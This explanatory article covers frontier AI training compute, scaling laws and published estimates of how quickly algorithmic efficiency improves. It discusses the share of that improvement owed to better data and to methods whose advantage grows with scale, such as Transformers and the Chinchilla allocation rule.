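# Why frontier AI progress depends on large training runs, and how much of algorithmic efficiency comes from better data

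## Training compute, scaling laws and the measure of efficiency

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how text continues. Its abilities depend on how much computation its developer uses to train it, and on how much performance the developer gets from each unit of computation. With better designs and better data, a developer can now match an older model using a small fraction of the computation that went into training the original. Yet the largest training runs have kept growing. Why do the leading developers still need them if a given capability takes less and less computation to reach?

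### What a training run computes

A model consists of parameters, adjustable numbers that together determine its output, and large models have many billions of them. Text enters the model as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. In post-training, which follows, developers train the model further, on worked examples or through reinforcement learning (in which successful outputs earn a reward), to shape it for particular tasks and behaviour. Both stages matter to the finished product. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of a model released in 2026, OpenAI credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning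 and alignment (efforts to make the model act as people intend).

Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and call the total for a model its training compute. Most language models are Transformers, a network design from 2017. For a dense Transformer, one that uses all its parameters on every token, Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) gives the usual shortcut:

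C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed, counting repeats. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Tracing the error back through the network, to find how each parameter contributed to it, takes about twice as many, bringing the total to six. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

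Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which activate only some of their parameters for any one token, so N must count only the active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters that activates 50 billion at a time takes about as much compute per training token as a dense model with 50 billion parameters.

Frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable in the world, seldom publish N or D. Outsiders can instead estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the length of the run in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed the run achieved, known as utilisation. For example, 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 2 × 10^15 operations a second and 40 percent utilisation, perform 8 × 10^19 useful operations a second and take about 145 days to reach 10^27. An error in any of these inputs carries through to the estimate. If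 the true utilisation was 30 percent, the total falls by a quarter.

The largest runs of 2026 are of about that size. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, gives estimates for five of OpenAI's models:

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 1 |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 5 × 10^21 | about 300 |
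| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 2.6 × 10^24 | about 140,000 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | over 1 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | almost 10^27 | over 50 million |

The figures draw on estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. The last figure is consistent with the hardware used. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described GPT-6 Astra as the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. It is less clear whether this is the largest run anywhere. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, the largest run known to Epoch AI was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A post on the forum LessWrong, *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, gives a rough figure of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for another leading model of 2026. The largest runs seem to be on the order of 10^27 FLOP, but the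 estimates are too rough to rank the top few.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000× in total. Training costs have risen more slowly, at 3.5× a year, because each dollar buys more computation than it did. A frontier-scale run therefore soon becomes affordable as an experiment. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month.

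### How loss falls as compute grows

A natural measure of pretraining is the model's loss on text kept out of training. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5 percent for the right token, and a loss of 2 to about 14 percent.

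Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow. A formula that describes the pattern is a scaling law. The best-known form comes from work that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, usually called the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are parameters and training tokens as before. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of training removes because many sentences could reasonably continue in several ways. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) used 1.9 for E in its own experiments. A/N^α is what limited model size adds to the loss, and B/D^β is what limited data adds. Researchers find the constants A, B, α and β by training many models of different sizes and fitting the curve to the results. The constants apply only to one model recipe (the architecture,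 optimizer and other training settings), one source of data and one test text, so a better recipe or better data changes them.

Because the two penalties are separate, a developer who keeps enlarging the model without adding data shrinks A/N^α towards zero but leaves B/D^β unchanged, and the loss stalls above E. Extra compute therefore has to go into both parameters and data. Researchers disagreed about how to divide it. Gundlach and colleagues recount that Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020 that developers put a smaller share of the increase into data, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Under the equal rule, a hundredfold increase in compute means ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens.

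Suppose, for simplicity, that α and β both equal 0.3. With parameters and tokens each growing as the square root of compute, both penalties shrink in proportion to C^(-0.15), and so does their sum, the reducible loss. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.15) times the compute, or about 100×. Halving it again takes another 100×, or about 10,000× the original compute.

Smaller steps follow the same pattern. Cutting the reducible loss from 1.0 to 0.9 takes about 2.0 times the compute. Cutting it from 0.9 to 0.8 multiplies the compute by a further 2.2, and the step from 0.6 to 0.5 multiplies it by 3.4. The multiplier for each equal reduction rises as the loss nears its floor. On these numbers, the 10,000-fold growth in compute since 2020 would by itself have reduced the reducible loss to a quarter of its starting value.

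A small fall in loss like this one can go with a large difference in what a model can do. Bhatia had three GPT models continue the words "Albert Einstein is known for". GPT-1 drifted into a rambling telephone conversation between a man called Albert and a woman called Veronica. GPT-2 produced a biography with the right general shape but many false details, such as a birth in Berlin. GPT-3.5 gave a mostly sensible summary of Einstein's physics and Nobel Prize. This is only a loose illustration, because OpenAI changed its data and methods between these models as well as the amount of compute.

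Scaling laws are also empirical. No theory guarantees that a curve fitted to small runs will hold for a run a thousand times larger.

### The efficiency gain and effective compute

The scaling law describes how loss falls as compute increases, with a fixed recipe and fixed data. To measure the effect of a change in the recipe or the data, researchers calculate how much compute it saves in reaching the same loss. If method A reaches a certain loss with 3 × 10^22 FLOP and method B reaches it with 10^22 FLOP, B needs a third of the compute, so its efficiency gain over A is 3×. Researchers also call this number a compute-equivalent gain or a compute multiplier.

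Gundlach and colleagues define the efficiency gain more formally. The gain f(C) is the number for which the new method, using compute C/f(C), performs as well as the old method A using compute C. They write the gain as a function of C because it may differ from one compute budget to another. A single figure such as "3×" is the gain at one chosen scale.

They measured gains by changing one component of a small Transformer at a time, such as the optimizer (the rule for updating the parameters), and recording how much compute each version took to reach a fixed loss. They also tested whether such gains multiply. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that a modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network it replaced, but the measured figure for all the changes together was 7.9 times. Some improvements evidently overlap, so multiplying published gains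 can overstate the total.

Effective compute combines the efficiency gain with the physical budget:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

A developer who spends 10^26 FLOP using a method with a 3× gain over a baseline method has an effective compute of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The result should match what the baseline method would have achieved with three times the compute. Effective compute has no meaning without a named baseline. With the exponents used above, a 3× gain at a fixed budget lowers the reducible loss by about 15 percent.

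Efficiency in this sense does not replace scale, because each gain multiplies whatever compute a developer already has. An essay on software progress in Epoch AI's newsletter Gradient Updates describes an efficiency gain as a leftward shift of the curve that relates compute to capability. A developer can then reach the old level of capability with less compute, or use the same compute to reach a higher level. A company that wants the best model available will usually do the latter, and will also increase its compute if it can. If it triples its efficiency and uses five times the compute, it has fifteen times the effective compute, while a competitor with the same methods and a fifth of the hardware has only three times.

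That reasoning treats the gain as one number that holds at every budget and for every purpose, and both assumptions are open to doubt.

### Loss and benchmark scores

Researchers can judge whether two methods perform equally well by comparing their loss on a fixed text or their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. The same change can produce quite different gains on the two measures.

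Whether training data is better, and by how much, depends on the measure. In a hypothetical example, a developer replaces some of the ordinary web pages in a corpus with textbooks and worked solutions. The new model needs as much compute as the old one to reach a loss of 2.5 on general web text, but only a quarter as much to reach 60 percent on a mathematics exam. The efficiency gain is 1×, or no improvement, on the first measure and 4× on the second. The results can differ this much because loss averages over every token in the test text, and very few tokens in general web text depend on mathematics. Loss measured on textbooks would probably have improved too.

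Researchers can use a test score to measure efficiency gains only when models score above chance and below the maximum. On a multiple-choice exam with four options, guessing earns 25 percent, and a small model may stay near that score over a wide range of training compute while its loss falls steadily. A very strong model may score near 100 percent. Between those limits, the measured gain may depend on which score researchers choose as the target.

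Post-training widens the difference. It can raise test scores considerably by teaching a model to follow a test's format or to reason at length before answering. This doesn't necessarily make the model better at predicting ordinary web text, and may make it worse. An efficiency measure based on pretraining loss will therefore miss much of what post-training contributes.

Benchmarks can overstate efficiency gains because, according to the Epoch AI essay, developers can tune a model to do well on tests in ways that don't carry over to real use. Its author guesses that this calls for only slightly more scepticism, since models do generalise to some extent, but can't be more precise. Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between the best models once those models score near the maximum, and few tests have lasted long enough to support comparisons over many years.

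Loss does not stop being useful in this way, but comparing models by loss requires the same test text and an adjustment for how each model divides it into tokens. A tokenizer that cuts text into fewer, longer pieces changes the loss per token even if the model has learned nothing more. Researchers can control these details in their own experiments but often can't for other people's models, so comparisons between released models tend to use benchmarks.

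One such comparison in the essay is between GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model it released in 2025. The two used about the same amount of training compute, yet gpt-oss-20b scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic and professional subjects. This is a large gain in efficiency, but architecture, training data and post-training all changed between the two models, so the comparison cannot show which of these changes produced it.

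### The two claims

The same essay suggests that researchers have misread where past gains came from, and its argument leads to two claims about efficiency.

If a method's gain changes with the amount of compute, a cheap test on a small model may give the wrong value for a frontier run, or even lead developers to choose the wrong method. One claim is that developers can therefore often learn what a method is worth at large scale only through expensive large runs. Developers would then need compute for the research that produces better methods as well as for the final training run that applies them. The essay also infers that fast progress in software may be hard to achieve unless training compute grows too.

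The other claim is that much of what the literature reports as algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Developers now filter web text more carefully, choose the mix of sources to build particular abilities, and increasingly train on text written by other models. A historical estimate that compares an old model with a new one counts the compute savings from better data together with those from better architectures and optimizers. The essay therefore calls the phrase "algorithmic progress" "probably a bit of a misnomer".

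The claims are compatible and may overlap. Better data could change the exponents of the scaling law as well as its other constants. The value of a dataset would then depend on the size of the training run, as the value of an architecture does.

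## How fast efficiency improves, and what the estimates count

The compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 3 to about 60 a year, depending on the estimate. All the estimates use data from models that developers had already trained. Researchers collect each model's date, training compute and performance, then work out how much of the improvement in performance the growth in compute can explain. Some fit a formula to many models at once, while others choose a level of performance and track the smallest amount of compute that has reached it.

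### Fitting a formula to past models

The standard figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected results for about 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, mostly from published papers, and used the 231 that had enough information. For each model they recorded the publication date, the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the perplexity on one of three standard texts, two of them drawn from Wikipedia. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 3 is a perplexity of about 20.

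They then took the Chinchilla scaling law and let parameters and tokens become more effective with each passing year:

L = A/(N × e^(aY))^α + B/(D × e^(bY))^β

Y is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the yearly rates at which parameters and tokens become more effective. The equation omits the irreducible loss E because the data were too noisy to estimate it well, and including it made little difference. Since training compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate a + b, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every ln 2/(a + b) years.

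The paper's central values work out to roughly 0.06 for a and 0.9 for b. Their sum, 0.96, corresponds to a gain of 2.6× a year. This is close to the median estimate of 2.7× a year (95 percent interval 1.8× to 6.3×), which means the required compute halves every 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3 months). In a later published version, Ho and colleagues gave a much wider 90 percent interval of about 2 to 22 months, or 1.5× to 64× a year.

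Ho and colleagues (2024) also estimate that better methods improved performance between 2014 and 2023 as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. This widely quoted figure is an extrapolation and is sensitive to the halving time. Over nine years, a halving time of 8.4 months gives about 7,400×, while 7.5 months gives about 22,000×. Ho and colleagues point out that they never observed a gain of even 10,000× between two actual models. They also found that physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so scale contributed more than efficiency did.

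### Tracking the least compute that reaches a fixed level

The alternative is to compare models directly, without a formula for how loss depends on scale. In an appendix to the 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues looked for later models that matched the perplexity of three older ones and recorded how much less compute the later models used. The compute needed halved every 5.9 months at GPT-2's perplexity, every 6.9 months at Gopher's and every 14.9 months at Megatron-LM's. They preferred the fitted formula because these estimates depended so much on the reference model.

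*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) applied this approach to models from 2023 to 2025. Scher measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and took most compute figures from Epoch AI's database. For each threshold on the index (5, 10, 15 and so on), Scher kept only the models that reached it with less compute than every earlier model that did, then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against release date. The slope gives the yearly rate at which the compute needed to reach that threshold fell.

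The rates ranged from 2.1× a year at a score of 50 to about 30,000× at a score of 45, with a median of 16×. Scher's average, weighted toward thresholds with more data, was 57×, hence the title. His overall estimate was more cautious, at 20× a year with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 200×.

Such a wide spread is a reason for caution about the method. Few models define each line, so one that used unusually much or little compute for its score can change the slope a lot. Grok 3 was the first model in the dataset to score 45, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less compute, though algorithms did not become tenfold more efficient in that week. At a score of 10, where only three models set the line, removing one of them can change the rate from 70× a year to 1.15×, or to about ten million. A reader objected that the results were driven by Grok 3 and Llama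 3.1 405B, both thought to have used a lot of compute for what they could do. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell to 44× but the median stayed at 16×, and the reader withdrew the objection. The median therefore seems the safer figure.

Comparing two models from one developer gives a similar order of magnitude. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, an efficiency gain of about 40× a year. The newer model was post-trained to reason at length before answering, but the versions without this post-training were also very close in ability.

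This method measures what Scher calls "catch-up". Once a company has reached some level of capability, others can reach it more cheaply, partly because they know it is possible and partly because they can train on the first model's output. Frontier progress is how much further the best available methods would take a developer with a fixed budget. Catch-up can be fast even when frontier progress is slow, because developers can train a model on a stronger one's output without learning how to build the stronger one more cheaply.

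### Fitted formulas with benchmark scores

To get round the short useful life of single benchmarks, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 of them. They assumed that each model has one capability score and each benchmark one difficulty, and that a model gets 50 percent when the two are equal. Fitting this to 1,324 results placed 179 models on a common scale, with GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then related capability to training compute:

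capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the capability a developer gains from extra compute when the recipe and data stay the same, and b is the capability that comes from everything else. Estimating k requires families of models that a developer trained in the same way at several sizes. Only Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 met this requirement, with four models each, and their average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×, each year.

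The result depends heavily on k. Using k from Llama 2 alone gives a rate of 4× a year, and using k from Llama 3.1 alone gives 20×. Estimating k from all models together gives a larger value, 0.22, and a rate of only 2.7×, but this k is probably too high because newer models have both more compute and better methods. Ho and colleagues (2025) also ran an ordinary regression of capability on compute and date, which gave 20×. When they tracked the least compute needed to reach fixed levels of capability, the median was 10×.

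*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a different measure, the time horizon from the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. The estimate works roughly as follows, in round numbers close to the paper's. The time horizon has doubled about every seven months, and 1 percent more compute lengthens it by about 0.45 percent, so effective compute must have grown about 14× a year. If physical compute grew 4× a year, efficiency gains account for the remaining factor of 3.5×. The paper's own estimate of the yearly efficiency gain is also 3.5×, with a 95 percent interval of 1.9× to 37×.

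| Source | Measure of performance | Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Perplexity, 2012–2023 | Fitted formula | 2.7× | 1.8×–6.3× (95% interval) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon, 2019–2025 | Fitted formula | 3.5× | 1.9×–37× (95% interval) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 38 benchmarks, mainly 2023–2025 | Fitted formula, k from model families | 6× | 1×–50× (across families) |
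| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Same | Regression | 20× | 7×–40× (95% interval) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Same | Least compute | 10× (median) | 2×–400× (across levels) |
| Scher | Ten-benchmark index, 2023–2025 | Least compute | 16× (median), 57× (weighted) | 2×–30,000× (across thresholds) |
| Scher | Catch-up | Overall judgement | 20× | 2×–200× (80% interval) |
| Anson Ho, for Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | Overall judgement | 10× | 2×–50× (80% interval) |

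Anson Ho, lead author of the 2024 and 2025 papers, gave the table's last figure in a 2026 essay that surveyed the others. Some ranges in the table reflect statistical uncertainty about a single estimate, some show how much estimates differ between levels of capability, and the 80 percent intervals are personal judgements.

### What goes into the remainder

Whitfill and colleagues subtract explicitly, but every estimate in the table is this kind of remainder. Researchers take the compute of the final training run, estimate how much improvement it should have produced, and credit the rest to algorithms. The remainder therefore includes the effects of architectures, optimizers, data and more careful tuning, as well as errors such as overestimating an old model's compute.

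Ho and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that when a newer model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss, they cannot tell from their formula whether the tokens are better or the algorithm makes better use of them. In their central estimates, the data term accounts for more than nine tenths of the yearly gain. This is weak evidence that data quality matters most, because the separate rates for parameters and tokens are so uncertain that neither differs significantly from zero. Ho also reports in the Epoch AI essay that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the split. Only the sum of the two rates is fairly stable.

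The same paper estimates that the switch to the Transformer, the best-known architectural change of the period, improved efficiency by 7.2×, with an interval of 3.3× to 46×. That is about a fifth of the 22,000× total on a logarithmic scale. The remainder has no such obvious source. Some of it may not reflect new ideas, because an old innovation can become more valuable as training runs grow. Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the remainder this way.

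Distillation complicates the estimates because they count only a model's own training run. Suppose a company uses 10^25 FLOP to train a model, then 10^24 FLOP to train a second model on its outputs, with equal results. The estimates would show a tenfold gain in efficiency, even though the company could not have trained the second model this way without the first. Ho and colleagues (2025) left out models they knew to be distilled, and including them changed the central estimate only from 6× to 5×. The effect of distillation could still be larger, because developers often do not disclose it and many recent models have probably learned from some synthetic data.

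The 2024 estimate, which is based on perplexity, probably misses most of the gain from data that developers aimed at particular skills, because better data can raise test scores while hardly changing the loss on general text. Estimates based on benchmarks include this gain and are mostly higher, but the difference does not measure how much data contributes, because they also cover later years and include some effects of post-training. In addition, the estimate based on time horizons, which also measures performance on tasks, is nearly as low as the 2024 estimate.

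The remainder can be roughly itemised by hand for a small model. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) does this for nanochat, an open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Nanochat costs about $73 to train, roughly 600× less than the $43,000 or so that GPT-2 cost seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for 6×, better learning algorithms for 5×, better use of the hardware for 2.5× and better data for 8×. These factors are guesses that multiply to the right total. If they are about right, data was the largest single factor, and everything except cheaper hardware contributed 100× in total, or 1.9× a year.

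### Objections to the estimates

The most serious objection is that developers' choice of how much compute to use may be related to the quality of their methods. The formula in the 2024 paper assumes that all developers have equally good methods in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this is false and that the error need not average out. If the developers with the best methods also train on the most data, the formula attributes some of the methods' gains to scale, and the estimate of progress is too low. If good methods instead let developers use less data, the estimate is too high. In a simulation with a true rate of 45 percent a year, Whitfill estimated 16.5 percent in a case of the first kind and 93 percent in a case of the second. Assumptions about how much developers differ affect the size of these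 errors but not their direction.

There is tentative evidence that the actual bias is upward. Controlled experiments put the exponent β, which governs how quickly loss falls with more data, at about 0.37, while the 2024 fit gives 0.04. The rate of progress equals a yearly improvement divided by this exponent, so the larger value makes progress about nine times slower. For the data term, that would mean 10 percent a year instead of roughly 2.5×. Whitfill calls this a first pass because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. One reason, which Ho and colleagues gave in the original paper, is that most of their models fall in a range of compute where it is hard to distinguish a steep scaling law from a shallow one using the data. In the Epoch AI essay, however, Ho says the criticism could be "quite a devastating rebuttal".

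Ho replies that different approaches all point to gains of several times a year. Individual cases do too. Comparing GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, for example, implies 2× to 5× a year. This agreement is some evidence, but it would be stronger if the approaches were independent. Whitfill notes that the same bias can affect almost any estimate drawn from released models. The 2025 paper avoids part of this bias by measuring the effect of compute within model families that share a training recipe, but it relies on only twelve models. Experiments that vary methods and compute separately would be better evidence.

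None of the estimates fully accounts for post-training. The 2024 paper excludes it by design. The benchmark studies use scores that reflect post-training, but their compute figures usually leave it out. Scher believes that post-training took less than a tenth of the pretraining compute for the vast majority of models in the dataset, with Grok 4 as an exception. If so, the omission matters little. Scher also uses scores from models at their highest reasoning effort, so some of the apparent saving in training compute is offset by extra compute each time someone uses the model. For post-training alone, the Epoch AI essay lists little more than a one-time gain of about 10× from early reasoning models on two benchmarks and an informal figure of 3× a year from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it.

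To test whether developers' tuning for benchmarks inflates the estimates, Ho and colleagues (2025) divided recent benchmarks into those on which a major developer had published a result and those on which none had. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, which equals about a fifth of a year's progress at the study's average rate or, with k at 0.168, a doubling of training compute. The difference was not statistically significant. Even if the difference is real, a one-time factor of two spread over several years would not explain a rate of 6× a year. The test is fairly weak, though, because a developer that trains heavily on mathematics or code may raise its scores in both groups.

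### Amodei's compute multipliers

Frontier developers have better data than any of these researchers, but they publish little of it. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every frontier company regularly finds "compute multipliers". He put most of them at around 1.2×, some at around 2×, and a few at around 10×. His team had estimated in 2020 that algorithmic progress was worth 1.68× a year, and he guessed about 4× for 2025.

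Byrnes objects that 4× a year for seven years would be about 16,000×, which is hard to reconcile with how little the basic Transformer has changed, and he suspects double counting. Suppose a company's chips run at 60 percent of peak speed. It buys many more, communication between the chips becomes a bottleneck, and utilisation drops to 40 percent. Engineers then bring it back to 60 percent, and the company may record a 1.5× efficiency gain. But if someone estimates compute from the number of chips and a steady 60 percent utilisation, the growth in compute already includes that gain, and multiplying the two figures counts it twice. The same happens when a new chip supports faster, less precise arithmetic and engineers adapt the training software to use it.

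Readers of the post replied that Amodei had given 4× as the current rate and had not applied it to the previous seven years. Byrnes accepted the correction but still read the essay as implying at least 3,000× over those years, which he found implausible. Another reader listed published utilisation figures of 30 percent for Megatron-LM in 2019, 46 percent for PaLM in 2022 and about 40 percent for Llama 3.1 in 2024. These figures support the part of the argument about engineering. A great deal of skilled work has gone into keeping utilisation roughly level. That work cannot add up to an exponential gain because utilisation cannot pass 100 percent.

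Amodei's essay does not itemise the 4× figure, so it is impossible to tell whether it counts anything twice. It does seem to count more than algorithms. Amodei defines a multiplier by the money it saves, says that new generations of hardware have the same effect, and notes just before giving the figure that the older estimate left out hardware and efficiency. Byrnes, citing Epoch AI, puts the improvement in computation per dollar at about 30 percent a year. If that rate is right, dividing 4× by 1.3 leaves about 3× a year for algorithms, data and engineering together.

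## Methods whose advantage grows with compute

Some methods save a larger share of compute in larger training runs, whereas a yearly rate of progress implies that the share is the same at every size. In very small runs, the Transformer was less than ten times as efficient as the type of network it replaced, but in large runs the ratio may have been in the hundreds. Once developers adopt such a method, measured efficiency rises every year as their runs get larger, even if nobody invents anything new.

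### How a gain comes to depend on scale

Suppose that the reducible loss, the part above the floor E, falls as aC^(-α) under an old method and as bC^(-β) under a new one. The constants a and b set the height of the two curves, and the exponents α and β set how steeply they fall. To match the old method at compute C, the new method needs some other amount of compute, C′:

b × C′^(-β) = a × C^(-α)

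Solving for C′ gives (b/a)^(1/β) × C^(α/β). The efficiency gain is C divided by C′:

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If α and β are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) cites the optimizer Muon as an example. With the right settings, Muon is about 40 percent more efficient than AdamW, the usual choice, across scales. The gain grows with compute if β is larger than α and shrinks if β is smaller. When it shrinks, a method that helps in small runs eventually does harm in large ones.

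A small difference in exponents can produce a large gain at high compute. If α is 0.105 and β is 0.15, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 21 percent under the old method and by 29 percent under the new one. The gain then grows as C^0.3, because 1 − 0.105/0.15 is 0.3. Since 10^0.3 is about 2, the gain doubles with every tenfold rise in compute. If the two methods tie at 10^18 FLOP, the gain is 2× at 10^19, 8× at 10^21 and 128× at 10^25. Below 10^18 FLOP the new method is worse, and it needs four times as much compute to match an old-method run of 10^16 FLOP.

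In this formula, C is the old method's compute. If C were the new method's compute, the same curves would give a larger gain, because the old method would have to run at a larger scale, where it is even further behind. In the example, the old method would need about 10^28 FLOP to match the new one at 10^25 FLOP, a gain of 1,000× rather than 128×. If the gain is constant, both definitions give the same number.

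### Ablations on a small Transformer

To find out which past innovations behave this way, Gundlach and colleagues began with the ablations already mentioned, in which they changed one component at a time. Their Transformer had 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and they trained it on 20 tokens per parameter. They tried several learning rates (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the parameters) for each version. The target was a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

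| Change | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising the signal before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87× |
| Optimizer: AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm, a simpler way to normalise | 1.09× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | under 1.05× |

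These gains are much smaller than the papers that introduced the innovations usually report. They also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer in the style of 2017 by reverting the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and schedule together. Based on the separate gains, the modern version should have been 3.55× as efficient, but the measured gain was 1.33×. Including the switch from the older type of network makes the shortfall larger, with a gain of 7.9× against a predicted 21.7×.

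Their explanation is that the parts of a design suit one another. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping in old parts one at a time exaggerates what each new part contributed. But the size of the shortfall depends on how they measure it. The 1.33× and 7.9× figures come from curves fitted to many runs, while individual training curves give 2.7× and 5.9×, so the overlap may be fairly mild for the four changes within the Transformer.

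### The LSTM and the Transformer

An LSTM (long short-term memory) reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. A Transformer can look back directly at every earlier token in its window. To compare how the two improve with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million on C4, a public collection of web text. They tuned the learning rate for each architecture at many sizes and used 40 tokens per parameter. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs of a 2017 model. For each architecture they then fitted a curve to the lowest loss reached at each level of compute, with the irreducible loss set at 1.9:

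| Architecture | Exponent | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |

The LSTM's curve is clearly the shallowest. The modern Transformer is 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a reducible loss of 3.4 (a total loss of 5.3) and 29 times as efficient at a reducible loss of 2.5, so the gain rises by a factor of 3.7. This is close to what the formula predicts. The power of C is 1 − 0.067/0.093, or 0.28, so the gain should rise by a factor of 1.9 for every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. The LSTM needs about a hundred times as much compute to get from the first loss to the second, so the gain should rise by a factor of 1.9 squared, or 3.6.

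The two Transformers have nearly the same exponent, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the changes between them as independent of scale. This is an approximation, since even a difference of 0.004 in the exponent would make the gain between them about 1.7 times as large over five orders of magnitude. They also found little difference in exponent between Transformers trained with SGD and with AdamW.

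### The Kaplan-to-Chinchilla correction

The other change whose value grows with scale is the move from the Kaplan rule for dividing compute between parameters and data to the Chinchilla paper's rule, which scales both equally. Under the Kaplan rule, parameters grow as C^0.73 and tokens only as C^0.27, where C is training compute.

For a run of 10^25 FLOP, the Kaplan rule gives a model of about 6.4 trillion parameters trained on only 260 billion tokens, while the fitted Chinchilla law gives about 120 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens. The Kaplan rule uses too little data for the size of the model, and the shortage gets worse with scale. The part of the loss that comes from limited data falls as C^(-0.076) under the Kaplan rule, while the whole reducible loss falls as C^(-0.154) under the Chinchilla rule. With these exponents, the gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule grows as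 about C^0.51 in very large runs, or about threefold for each tenfold rise in compute.

Gundlach and colleagues did not train models to measure this gain. They assumed that the Chinchilla scaling law is correct and calculated how much compute it would take to match a model of Kaplan proportions. Their formula gives these values:

| Compute under the Kaplan rule (FLOP) | Gain from the Chinchilla rule |
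|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.0× |
| 10^20 | 1.2× |
| 10^21 | 1.9× |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.7× |
| 10^23 | 7× |
| 10^25 | 46× |

At 10^19 FLOP, the two rules prescribe almost the same model, which may be why the mistake lasted two years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake made little difference until training runs became very large, and that finding it took an expensive set of large runs.

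In this case the gain grows with compute even though the scaling law stays the same. Developers change only how they allocate compute, so a better allocation rule can have the same effect as a better architecture.

### Extrapolating to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the budget they use for 2023. In the latest version of the paper the gains at that scale are:

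352× (LSTM to Transformer) × 3.7× (Kaplan to Chinchilla) × 2.6× (everything independent of scale) ≈ 3,360×

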